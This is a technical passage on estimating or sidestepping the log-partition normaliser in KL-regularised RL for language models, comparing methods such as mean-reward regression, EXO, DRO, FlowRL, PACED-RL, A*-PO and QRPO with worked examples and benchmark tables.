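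Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, the starting policy succeeds 10% of the time, and beta is 0.1. Then Z is 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(10), or about 2,204, and beta log Z is 0.770. The table shows what happens with eight samples. Its last two columns give the regression's target log-ratio.

| Correct answers in eight | Chance | Estimate of beta log Z | Log-ratio for a wrong answer | Log-ratio for a correct answer |
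|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 | none sampled |
| 1 | 38% | 0.792 | −7.92 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.861 | −8.61 | 1.39 |
| 3 or more | 4% | 0.902 or more | −9.02 or less | 0.98 or less |
| True value | | 0.770 | −7.70 | 2.30 |

The average estimate is 0.466, well below the true value. The variation is a more serious problem than the bias, because the regression's target for a wrong answer depends on which other answers are in its group. If all eight answers are wrong, the target leaves their probabilities unchanged, but if one of the eight is correct, the target makes each wrong answer about 2,800 times less likely.

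More samples help once the group usually contains several correct answers. With 100 samples, the bias in beta log Z is only about 0.005. But if the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 samples contain no correct answer.

### Replacing the normaliser with the mean reward

Kimi K1.5 uses the group's mean reward in place of beta log Z(x). Du and colleagues justify this by noting that the two become equal as beta grows. For large beta, beta log Z is approximately the mean reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2 beta. In the example with a 10% success rate, the mean reward is 0.1 at every beta:

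| beta | beta log Z |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 |

The mean reward approximates beta log Z well when beta is 10 and poorly when beta is 0.1. With eight samples and a beta of 0.1, its root-mean-square error is 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the logarithmic formula. The mean reward's stability must therefore come from something other than accuracy.

The gradient offers an explanation. Each step raises a response's log-probability in proportion to

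r(x, y) − constant − beta × log-ratio

where the constant is either beta log Z(x) or the mean reward. At the start of a round, the log-ratio is zero and the constant is just a baseline, so on average both choices give the same gradient. They differ in noise, and later in the round they also differ in direction, because the samples no longer come from the current policy.

When one of eight sampled answers is correct, subtracting the mean reward gives the correct answer an initial push of 0.875 and each wrong answer a push of −0.125, so the eight pushes sum to zero. Subtracting the logarithmic estimate instead gives the correct answer 0.208 and each wrong answer −0.792, for a total of −5.3. Training then mostly suppresses wrong answers, and, as with DPO, the lost probability may go to unsampled wrong answers.

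### The penalty hidden in the mean reward

In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask what the regression would converge to if the mean reward were known exactly. They also report that Moonshot AI used the method for the later Kimi K2.

Let u be a response's new probability divided by its starting probability, and let A be its reward minus the mean reward. The regression tries to make log u equal to A/beta. In the 10% example, this means a log-ratio of 9 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The probabilities would then add up to about 811, so no policy can match both values. The best one minimises the average of (log u − A/beta)² over the starting policy's responses, subject to the average of u being 1. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for this constraint gives

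beta log u + (λ/beta) u = A

and therefore

u = exp( A/beta − W( (λ/beta²) exp(A/beta) ) )

Here W is the Lambert W function, where W(z) is the number w that satisfies w exp(w) = z. The KL solution corrects the log-ratio by the same amount for every response, but the Lambert W correction is larger for responses with higher rewards, which limits how much their probabilities can rise.

Solving the 10% case numerically gives λ = 0.0094. The probability of correct answers rises by a factor of 7.46, and that of wrong answers falls to 0.282 of its starting value. The success rate becomes 74.6%. With the exact normaliser, the factors would be 9.996 and 0.00045, and the success rate 99.96%. The difference depends strongly on the starting point:

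| Success rate before | After the exact KL update | After the mean-reward update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 74.6% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.7% |

Further rounds can make up the difference. From 1%, a second mean-reward round would reach 95%, and from 10% it would exceed 99.9%.

Xu and colleagues prove that the mean-reward solution is also the exact maximiser of

E[r] − beta KL(policy || start) − (λ/(2 beta)) × chi-squared(policy || start)

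where the chi-squared divergence is the average of (u − 1)² over the starting policy's responses. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a response's probability increases by a large factor. In the 10% case, the chi-squared penalty at the solution is 0.217, while the KL penalty is 0.118. The hidden penalty is therefore almost twice the one the developers chose.

Reducing beta doesn't remove the chi-squared penalty. For 0/1 rewards, its coefficient λ/(2 beta) approaches p(1 − p)/2 as beta approaches zero, where p is the starting success rate. The coefficient is largest when p is one half, but the table shows the strongest restraint at low success rates because the penalty also depends on the divergence, which is larger when p is low. A policy that always succeeds has a chi-squared divergence of (1 − p)/p from the starting policy, so its penalty is (1 − p)²/2, which is 0.405 when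 p is 10% and 0.005 when p is 90%.

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* also mentions a method by Bartoldson and colleagues that estimates log Z(x) with a different group average. The method subtracts the log-ratio from r/beta for each sample, then averages the results over the group. This average equals the mean reward divided by beta at the start of a round, and it equals log Z(x) exactly when the policy reaches the target. The sum of squared deviations from the average is proportional to the sum of squared differences between all pairs in the group. The method is therefore equivalent to applying REBEL's regression to every pair, and it has no hidden chi-squared penalty.

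### Does the extra restraint help?

The error analysis by Xu and colleagues finds a trade-off. In an ideal round, the exact normaliser removes a larger share of the failures. But a real round also has errors from limited samples, incomplete optimisation and misestimated log-ratios. Their bound for 0/1 rewards has the form

new failure rate ≤ (1 − η) × old failure rate + C exp(B₊/2) × [ B √(log(P/δ)/n) + √ε + √D ]

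It holds with probability at least 1 − δ under these definitions:

- η is the share of failures that the ideal update removes.
- B is a limit on the size of any candidate's log-ratio, and B₊ is a limit on how far it can rise above zero.
- P is the number of candidate policies, which must include the ideal update.
- n is the number of samples, and C is a constant.
- ε is the optimisation error.
- D is the average squared error in the log-ratios that the regression tries to fit.

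In the 10% example, η is 0.9995 for the exact normaliser and 0.72 for the mean reward. The largest log-ratio in either direction is 7.7 for the exact normaliser and 2.0 for the mean reward, so B can be smaller with the mean reward.

The estimation error D depends on whether n is larger than about 1/p, the number of samples needed to expect one success. With fewer samples, the bound on D for the logarithmic estimate can be as large as 1/beta², or 100 in the example. In simulations with a beta of 0.05 and success rates from 1% to 20%, the logarithmic estimate had much larger errors than the mean reward did when both the success rate and the number of samples were small.

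With many samples, the logarithmic estimate can do better than the mean reward. Its bound stops growing as beta shrinks, while a separate bound for the mean-reward method still grows in proportion to 1/beta². The theory therefore supports using the mean reward only for hard questions with few samples.

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using 16 responses per prompt and a reward of 1 or −1. They collected responses to 512 prompts at a time and made 16 updates before sampling again. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts per problem.

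| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 16 updates per batch | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO, 16 updates per batch | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient on fresh samples | 18.5 | not reported |
| Mean-reward regression, best beta | 19.6 | 44.0 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips one ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token. Mean-reward regression scored 17.6% to 19.6% on the smaller model at the three betas tested (0.005, 0.01 and 0.02). On the larger model, it scored 42.6% at a beta of 0.01 and 44.0% at 0.1. Regression with the logarithmic estimate was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger beta.

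The gain over GRPO is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden penalty. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. On the smaller model, an ordinary policy gradient with fresh samples came within about one point of the regression, which suggests that handling stale samples well explains much of the gain. The practical benefit of reusing each batch was that training ran about 4.5 times as fast per token as when sampling afresh for every update. On the larger model, GSPO did equally well.

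The runs also stopped far short of the theorem's solution, which is the exact minimum of a regression. Each response contributed to only one update per round. The experiments' loss also divided each response's error by its length, which changes the minimum. The measured log-ratios did follow the predicted pattern. The largest decreases in probability were smaller with the mean reward than with the logarithmic estimate, and they grew as accuracy improved. But the initial pushes described earlier would also make the logarithmic estimate suppress wrong answers more strongly, so this pattern doesn't show that the chi-squared penalty caused the stability.

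### Weighting the samples against one another

A group of samples can also approximate the target without a separate estimate of log Z(x). We draw K responses from the reference policy and give each the weight

weight_i = exp(r_i/beta)/( exp(r_1/beta) + … + exp(r_K/beta) )

These weights are self-normalised. Their denominator is K times the sample estimate of Z(x), so they always add up to one. We estimate the average of any quantity under the target by taking its weighted average over the samples. This estimate is biased for finite K but converges to the true average as K grows.

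In the three-response example with beta equal to 1, suppose four draws give A, A, B and C. Their weights are 0.083, 0.083, 0.225 and 0.610. Adding the two weights for A gives probabilities of 0.165, 0.225 and 0.610 for A, B and C, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 under the target.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, use such weights in a method called EXO, which minimises the reverse KL. They rewrite KL(policy || target) as an average over the reference policy's responses, so that the samples and their rewards can be stored in advance. For each group, EXO compares two sets of weights. The first comes from the rewards, as above. The second comes from the policy:

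policy weight_i = ratio_i/( ratio_1 + … + ratio_K ), where ratio_i = policy(y_i | x)/reference(y_i | x)

The loss is the KL divergence from the policy weights to the reward weights. When training starts from the reference policy, every ratio is 1, so each policy weight in the example is 0.25. When the policy matches the target distribution, each ratio is exp(r_i/beta)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels when the ratios are normalised, so the two sets of weights match and the loss is zero.

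The target therefore minimises the loss for any K, even though the gradient matches that of the full reverse KL only as K tends to infinity. Like pair losses, EXO does not determine the combined probability of the sampled responses. With two samples, EXO's loss is the KL divergence used in preference distillation with the two distributions swapped, except that EXO measures the policy relative to the reference.

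When only human choices are available, EXO gives the preferred response a weight of 1 − ε and the rejected one a weight of ε, for a small positive ε. A zero weight would make the reverse KL infinite. The smoothing also limits the implied reward gap. If ε is 0.01, the optimal gap for a pair is log 99, or about 4.6.

Ji and colleagues compare EXO with a version of DPO that uses several samples (K) per prompt and takes its labels from the reward weights. They prove that the gradient of this DPO version approaches that of the forward KL as K grows. The proof doesn't establish that ordinary DPO, with two responses and one label, behaves like forward KL minimisation. EXO and the multi-sample DPO can learn from the same samples and rewards and differ only in the direction of the divergence, so an experiment comparing them is useful.

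On TL;DR with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset:

| Method | Training signal | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferences | 30.5 |
| EXO | Preferences | 55.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 52.0 |
| DPO with reward weights | Reward model | 41.0 |
| EXO | Reward model | 64.0 |
| Best of 128 samples | Reward model | 60.0 |

The 23-point gap between the two methods that use reward weights is good evidence that the loss matters. However, both methods used the same settings, which may have suited EXO better. In a smaller test on positive film reviews, increasing K brought EXO's trade-off between reward and KL close to a limit. DPO with reward weights improved when K rose to 4 but got worse when it rose to 8.

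### Importance weights for the forward KL

The forward KL requires samples from the target, which are hard to draw directly. Distributional policy gradients draw from another distribution, called the proposal, and correct with importance weights. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, write the target without its normaliser as P(x, y). For the usual target, P is reference × exp(r/beta). Each update then moves the parameters along

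( P(x, y)/proposal(y | x) ) ∇log policy(y | x)

For a single prompt, leaving out Z(x) changes only the step size. The update either pushes a sampled response's probability up or doesn't push it at all. Other responses lose probability only because the total must remain one.

The method starts with the original model as the proposal, which can be very slow if the target requires something rare. One experiment required the word "amusing", which appeared in about 6 of every 100,000 texts from the original model, so at first only those samples had nonzero weight. The algorithm replaces the proposal with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target in forward KL. If the new proposal uses the word in a tenth of its texts, one sample in ten has nonzero weight. If the proposal matched the target exactly, all weights would be equal and the method would reduce to supervised training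 on samples from the target.

Khalifa and colleagues also use self-normalised weights to choose the target distribution. They wanted half of a model's biographies to be about women, but the original model produced only 7.4%. They reweighted samples from that model and adjusted the exponent until the weighted share was close to 50%. When this is the only requirement, the reweighting multiplies the relative probability of a biography about a woman by about 12.5. After training, the share rose to about 36%, most of the way to 50%.

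In 17 experiments with strict requirements, such as including a word or having a positive tone, the method came closer to the target than three reinforcement-learning baselines and produced more varied text. One baseline, PPO with a KL penalty, satisfied the requirements slightly more often, but when trained to write very positive text, it produced the same sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. With a 0/1 reward, the optimum of its objective multiplies a response's probability by at most one divided by the original model's success rate, so it would repeat the sentence this often only if the original model already wrote it often. The repetition therefore looks like a failure of training rather than a property of the KL-penalised target.

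### When a few weights dominate

A large group can carry little information if one or two responses have nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, K, when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. When many samples are drawn from the reference policy and weighted by exp(r/beta), its expected ratio to K is about Z(x)² divided by the average of exp(2r/beta) under that policy.

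With 0/1 rewards and a small beta, this share is roughly the success rate. Correct answers all have the same weight and wrong ones have almost none, so at a success rate of 10%, only about 10 of 100 samples count. The main danger is a group with no correct answers, because all its weights are equal and there is no sign of a problem in them.

Graded rewards can be worse. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective share is exp(−s²/beta²), and the target's average reward is s²/beta higher than the reference policy's. The last column below gives the chance that a response from the reference policy reaches the target's average.

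| s/beta | Effective size of 1,000 samples | Chance of reaching the target's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 | 31% |
| 1 | 368 | 16% |
| 2 | 18 | 2.3% |
| 3 | about 1 | 0.13% |

Halving beta from s to s/2 reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 20. When s/beta is 3, a group of eight will almost never contain a response typical of the target. The weights then mostly identify the best of eight ordinary responses.

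EXO's policy weights have a further problem, because they depend on the probabilities of whole responses. In the summarisation experiment of *Beyond RLHF*, RLHF policies ended with a KL divergence of about 25 from the reference policy. A response with a log-ratio of 25 is about 70 billion times as likely under such a policy as under the reference. A few stored samples from the reference policy would contain almost nothing that the trained policy typically writes. EXO can still learn from their relative rewards, but the theorem about infinitely many samples is then of little use for predicting the gradient it follows.

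Sampling from a policy that is already close to the target makes the weights more even. Increasing beta does too, but it also changes the target. In both cases, the estimate still depends on a small group of samples for each prompt. Methods that learn the normaliser or calculate it in advance try to avoid this dependence.

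## Can the normaliser be learned, or fixed in advance?

Developers can learn the normaliser by training a network to predict log Z(x) from the prompt, or fix it before training by estimating log Z(x) from the reference policy's responses. They can also replace each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses, which makes Z(x) a known number but changes the target. An accurate normaliser matters most when the responses come from a stored dataset or an older policy, because it acts only as a baseline when they are sampled from the current policy.

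### Learning the value of a prompt

The highest J that any policy can reach on prompt x is beta log Z(x), because J(policy) = beta log Z(x) − beta KL(policy || target). The reinforcement learning term for this is the optimal value of the prompt, V*(x). In the three-response example it is 1.027.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, use this value to learn from data in which each prompt has only one response and a score, such as a user's thumbs up or down. Pair losses can't use such data, because cancelling the normaliser takes a second response. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains the policy together with a value network V on the loss

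½ [ r(x, y) − V(x) − beta log( policy(y | x)/reference(y | x) ) ]²

They prove that only the target and V* together bring the loss to zero, provided the data can include exactly the responses the reference policy can produce. When the loss is zero, the policy equals reference × exp((r − V)/beta) for every response. Those probabilities add to one only if V(x) = beta log Z(x).

For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − beta × log-ratio over the data. So if the data come from the reference policy, V in the example starts at 0.7, the mean reward, and rises to 1.027 as the policy approaches the target.

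With fresh samples, V(x) is only a baseline, so an error in it doesn't change the average gradient. But the score doesn't average to zero under a stored dataset, so Richemond and colleagues warn that V is more than a baseline there. If V is wrong and stays fixed, the policy that minimises the loss satisfies

| log( policy(y | x)/target(y | x) ) | ≤ (2/beta) × max | ( V_best(x) − V(x) ) ( 1 − policy/data ) |

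where V_best is the best value for that policy, data is the distribution that produced the responses, and the maximum is over all responses. A given error in V does more damage when beta is small. The mean-reward regression described earlier is a special case, in which V stays at 0.1 in the example with a 10% success rate while V_best reaches 0.194. That gap produces the hidden chi-squared penalty.

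The experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback dataset. PaLM 2, another language model, judged the answers. DRO's answers beat those of its starting model 78.9% of the time at the smaller size and 81.5% at the larger. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), another method for single responses, treats the normaliser as the same for every prompt in a batch. DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger.

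In shorter runs on the smaller model, DRO beat its starting model 76.6% of the time when the value network V gave each prompt its own value, and 72.1% when the whole batch shared one value. Learning how the normaliser varies between prompts therefore helped. The win rate fell to 55.5% when the policy and V shared one network, so DRO's main drawback is having to store and train a second network.

### Trajectory balance and FlowRL

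Researchers on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) reached the same loss from another direction. These networks build objects such as molecules step by step and aim to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. One can picture an amount Z of water entering at the start, dividing at each step and arriving at each finished object in the amount R. Trajectory balance requires the flow along every path to match:

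Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R × (product of backward probabilities)

A backward probability says which earlier state led to the present one. Text grows one token at a time, so each unfinished response has only one predecessor and all the backward probabilities are 1. With R = reference × exp(r/beta), the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides is

[ log Z(x) + log policy(y | x) − log reference(y | x) − r(x, y)/beta ]²

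This is DRO's loss multiplied by 2/beta².

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies trajectory balance to reasoning models. It averages the language model's internal representation over the prompt's tokens and feeds the result to a small three-layer network, which outputs log Z(x). The paper proves that when samples are drawn from the current model, the loss has the same average gradient as the reverse KL, apart from a factor of 2. The proof holds for any value of Z(x), so it gives no reason to learn Z accurately in that case.

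Their final loss also differs from trajectory balance in ways that change its target. They standardise the rewards within each group, and they divide the log-ratio by the response's length, |y|, because gradients exploded on answers of up to 8,000 tokens. With r̂ as the standardised reward, the loss is now zero when

log-ratio = |y| ( r̂(x, y)/beta − log Z(x) )

For responses of 1,000 tokens, this is the usual target with beta a thousand times smaller. It also favours long correct answers over short ones. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are correct, and half of the correct ones have 500 tokens and the other half 1,500. With FlowRL's beta of 1/15, the optimum would give the short correct answers 34% of the probability, the long ones 66% and wrong answers almost none.

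FlowRL therefore doesn't aim at the distribution that its derivation starts from. The trained models were also far from an optimum that almost never answers wrongly, as their average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems shows:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |

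The 7B model scored higher with FlowRL than with GRPO on MATH-500 (67.0% against 57.1%), but lower on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems (54.5% against 64.5%). When GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of solutions to AIME problems, FlowRL's scored nearly twice as high as PPO's.

FlowRL reuses each batch for several updates, so it corrects for stale samples by multiplying the loss by a clipped importance weight for the whole response. Without that weight, the 7B model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the learned normaliser with a simpler estimate of it.

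### Replacing the normaliser with a batch average

One simpler estimate is the group average from Bartoldson and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier, which requires several responses to each prompt. For response i, let

s_i = r_i/beta − log-ratio_i

The average of s_i over the k responses, written s̄, takes the place of the learned log Z(x). Putting it into the trajectory balance loss gives the variance of s:

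(1/k) [ (s_1 − s̄)² + … + (s_k − s̄)² ]

Researchers call this version VarGrad. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that use it, including trajectory balance with asynchrony (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2025), in which some machines generate responses while others train.

As noted earlier, this loss is equivalent to matching every pair of responses. Expanding the squared differences over all ordered pairs gives

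sum of (s_i − s_j)² = 2k × (sum of s_i²) − 2 × (sum of s_i)² = 2k × (sum of (s_i − s̄)²)

The variance is therefore half the average squared difference between pairs. In the three-response example with beta equal to 1, one sample of each response gives s values of 0, 1 and 2 at the start of training. The squared differences for the three distinct pairs are 1, 1 and 4. Their sum is 6, and the sum of squared deviations from the mean is a third of that, 2. Each difference s_i − s_j is the relative reward divided by beta, minus the difference in log-ratios, so minimising the variance applies REBEL's regression to all pairs.

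Richemond and colleagues derive the variance by choosing the best V for each policy, then rewrite it in terms of pairwise differences. They add that replacing the relative reward with a recorded preference gives the IPO loss. The pairwise formula they print omits a factor of ½, which doesn't affect the minimiser.

Deviations from the mean sum to zero, so differentiating through s̄ doesn't change the gradient. The gradient is a sum of the responses' log-probability gradients, each weighted in proportion to s_i − s̄. When the samples come from the current policy, this is the ordinary policy gradient, with the log-ratio in the return and the group mean as a baseline. The variance loss differs from the policy gradient only when training reuses samples from another policy.

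The variance loss needs at least two responses to each prompt and, like pair losses, doesn't penalise the policy for making all of a prompt's stored responses less likely by the same factor. If they all become ten times less likely, every s_i rises by log 10 and the variance stays the same. A learned V(x) doesn't prevent this if it's free to adjust, because it can rise by beta log 10 and leave DRO's loss unchanged. DRO's proof excludes such solutions only by assuming that the data cover all possible responses.

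Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics questions, and found that replacing FlowRL's learned normaliser with the batch average sped up training and raised test accuracy. This is the most direct comparison of the two, but it covers only one small model. It suggests that learning Z isn't worthwhile for normalisation alone when several responses per prompt are available.

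### Using the learned normaliser to measure difficulty

Kim and colleagues propose another use for the learned normaliser, which is to choose the prompts for training. Questions that a model answers correctly about half the time tend to teach it most, but finding them usually requires extra sampling. Their method, PACED-RL, replaces the reference policy in the trajectory balance loss with the policy that produced the latest samples, here called the old policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best fitted normaliser then satisfies

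beta log Z_fit(x) = old policy's accuracy on x + beta KL(old policy || policy)

The last term is small because each update changes the policy only slightly. Its average stayed below 0.004 in their measurements, so they drop it and use beta log Z_fit as an estimate of accuracy.

The network in effect learns the mean reward rather than the true log normaliser, although the paper calls what it learns the optimal partition function. With a beta of 0.05 and an accuracy of 10%, the fitted value is about 0.10, while the true beta log Z is 0.885. The two would agree only if the policy reached the target defined by the old policy before the old policy changed. The mean reward is more useful here because the true value would be 0.885, 0.965 and 0.995 for accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, and a small error in that value would cause a large error in the estimated difficulty.

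At each step, PACED-RL selects the questions whose estimated accuracy is closest to 50%. It also replays recent correct answers, giving priority to questions on which the estimate was most wrong. Estimating the difficulty of the whole dataset took at most 0.11 seconds, while a training step took more than five minutes.

The estimates are informative but rough. Their correlation with observed accuracy stayed above 0.5 after about 20 steps. Given two versions of a problem, one made harder by a small edit, the network identified the harder one 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

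The next table compares methods after 150 training steps on DeepScaleR. Dynamic Sampling and LILO test more questions than they need and keep the informative ones. MoPPS predicts each question's accuracy from its past results. The accuracy figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, and the last column is relative to GRPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Responses generated |
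|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 | 1 |
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 | 1 |
| Dynamic Sampling | 31.2 | 39.4 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| LILO | 31.2 | 40.1 | 4 |
| MoPPS | 30.4 | 38.6 | 1 |
| PACED-RL | 32.1 | 40.1 | 1 |

PACED-RL matched or beat the methods that generated two to four times as many responses. But without the replay, its score on the smaller model fell to 30.2%, slightly below MoPPS. The learned normaliser therefore seems to measure difficulty about as well as a record of past results, and much of PACED-RL's lead comes from reusing correct answers.

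FlowRL did worse than GRPO in this comparison, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues reported. These runs used different base models and training questions from theirs and limited answers to 3,072 tokens instead of 8,192, so FlowRL's advantage may depend on the setting.

### Estimating the normaliser once

The reference policy doesn't change during training, so neither does Z(x). A*-PO, a method from 2025, takes advantage of this. It first draws several responses to each prompt from the reference policy and stores V̂(x), which is beta times the logarithmic estimate of log Z(x) described earlier. Training then minimises the same squared error as DRO with V̂(x) held fixed, using one fresh response to each prompt:

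[ r(x, y) − V̂(x) − beta log( policy(y | x)/reference(y | x) ) ]²

Kimi K1.5's regression can't reuse an estimate in this way, because its starting policy changes from round to round.

The main drawback is the sampling needed before training. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, this takes 80,000 responses. Ten training passes with one response per prompt add another 100,000, for a total of 180,000. Ten passes with groups of eight would take 800,000. The saving disappears if the estimates need many more samples or if training makes only one pass.

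As before, the estimate is unreliable when correct answers are rare, because V̂ is 0 for any prompt whose samples are all wrong. With 64 samples, this happens for 0.1% of prompts with a success rate of 10%, but for 53% of those with a success rate of 1%. When at least one sample is correct, a small beta helps, because a twofold error in the estimated success rate changes V̂ by only about beta log 2, or 0.07.

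With fresh samples, an error in V̂ only adds noise to the gradient, so it does less harm than it would with a stored dataset. If V̂ is exact, that noise disappears once the policy reaches the target, because every response then has r − beta × log-ratio = V* and contributes zero gradient.

### Fixing the normaliser with quantiles

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), also from 2025, changes the reward so that Z(x) doesn't have to be estimated. Let q(x, y) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than y. A response that scores higher than 90% of the reference policy's responses has a q of 0.9, whatever its original reward.

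If no two responses have the same reward, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The normaliser is then an integral that is the same for every prompt:

Z = the integral of exp(q/beta) from q = 0 to q = 1 = beta ( exp(1/beta) − 1 )

When beta is 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and beta log Z is 0.770. The policy can then learn from single responses, stored or fresh, by minimising

[ q(x, y) − beta log Z − beta log( policy(y | x)/reference(y | x) ) ]²

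Because Z is fixed, a response's target log-ratio doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. The policy also can't lower the probabilities of all the stored responses together without raising the loss.

The quantile still has to be estimated from samples. With n responses from the reference policy, its standard error is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.11 for 20 responses. Dividing by a beta of 0.1 gives a standard error of up to 1.1 in the target log-ratio. That is substantial, but one exceptionally high reward can't dominate the estimate as it can when estimating Z(x) from exponentiated rewards.

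The new target, reference × exp(q/beta)/Z, depends on the rewards only through their ranking. Doubling every reward, or making the best one a thousand times larger, leaves it unchanged. With beta at 0.1, the target's KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.30 on every prompt, regardless of how much there is to gain. The target can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of about 1/beta, or 10. If the only excellent response appears once in a million samples from the reference policy, it appears about ten times in a million under the target.

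The formula fails when answers tie on reward, as they nearly always do when rewards are only 0 or 1. Suppose the reference policy succeeds with probability p. Every wrong answer then has q = 1 − p and every correct one has q = 1, so the gap between them is only p. With p at 10% and beta at 0.1, the true normaliser is about 9,495. With the formula's value of 2,203 instead, the policy's target probabilities would add to 4.3.

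Using the correct normaliser doesn't restore the original target. The table shows the target's success rate when beta is 0.1. The last column gives tied responses the midpoint of the quantile range they occupy, so the gap between wrong and correct answers is 0.5 for every p.

| Reference success rate | Original 0/1 reward | Quantile reward | Quantile reward, middle of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 1.1% | 60% |
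| 10% | 99.96% | 23% | 94% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

With 0/1 rewards, the target under the plain quantile reward is hardly better than the reference policy on the questions where that policy does worst. Quantiles also have no advantage in this setting, because the original normaliser is 1 − p + p exp(1/beta), and only p, the reference policy's probability of earning a reward of 1, has to be estimated. The method suits reward models with finely graded scores.

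### The value of an unfinished response

The optimal value also exists for a response that is only partly written. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define what amounts to the soft value function:

V*(x, prefix) = beta log E[ exp( r(x, y)/beta ) ]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the prefix. For an empty prefix this is beta log Z(x), and for a finished response it is the reward. The target's next-token probabilities follow directly:

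target(token | prefix) = reference(token | prefix) × exp( ( V*(prefix + token) − V*(prefix) )/beta )

These probabilities add to one over the vocabulary, so anyone who knew V* could sample from the target one token at a time.

This value differs from the mean reward. In the earlier example of two opening tokens, D and E, the mean reward after either token is 1. But with beta equal to 1, the soft value after E is log((1 + exp(2))/2) = 1.43, because the policy can learn to choose the ending with a reward of 2 over the one with a reward of 0. The target distribution therefore favours E.

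*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) applies this idea to stored data. The language model represents the value of each possible next step, a second network represents the value of the current state, and training fits both to the soft Bellman equation. When the only reward comes at the end, this equation requires each token's log-ratio to equal the change in soft value divided by beta. Summing this equality over a whole response gives DRO's condition again.

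An ordinary success probability is easier to learn than a soft value, and developers sometimes use it instead. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train agents that operate websites by regressing each action's log-ratio on an estimate of how much the action helps. Their value network predicts the chance of success. Their formula for the optimal policy has no separate normaliser, which is correct for soft values but not for success probabilities, whose exponentiated weights generally add to more than one, as in the mean-reward method. Gemma3-12B trained this way still reached a 43.0% success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, compared with 35.1% when trained with WebRL, an earlier method. The training also added rewards for intermediate goals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the regression.

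Small errors in the learned values of unfinished responses can also accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, in which the target is uniform over strings that don't contain *c*. Suppose the learned exp(V/beta) is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*. The sampler then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 tokens, the total variation distance from the target (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that don't overlap) reaches about 0.55. To prevent this, they let the sampler occasionally delete tokens and try again, with probabilities chosen so that errors at intermediate steps don't accumulate with length.

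## Does the trained policy reach the target, and is the target what was wanted?

Developers rarely know how close a trained policy is to its target, because measuring the distance requires log Z(x). In the small models where researchers have measured it, training sometimes stopped far from the target. Reaching the target isn't always desirable, because the target may concentrate on one kind of answer, and it magnifies errors in the reward exponentially.

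### Measuring the remaining distance

Rearranging the identity for J gives

KL(policy || target) = log Z(x) − J(policy)/beta

For policies that share a reward, a beta and a reference policy, J therefore ranks them by their distance from the target. It can't rank policies trained with different betas, because each beta has its own target and normaliser.

At the target, the return r − beta × log-ratio is the same for every response, so if sampled responses have different returns, the policy hasn't reached the target. This check doesn't require log Z, but a policy can pass it without reaching the target. In the three-response example with beta equal to 1, a policy could answer A 38% of the time, B 62% of the time and never C. Both of its responses would have a return of 0.274, yet its reverse KL to the target would be 0.753, because it never produces C, the most probable response under the target.

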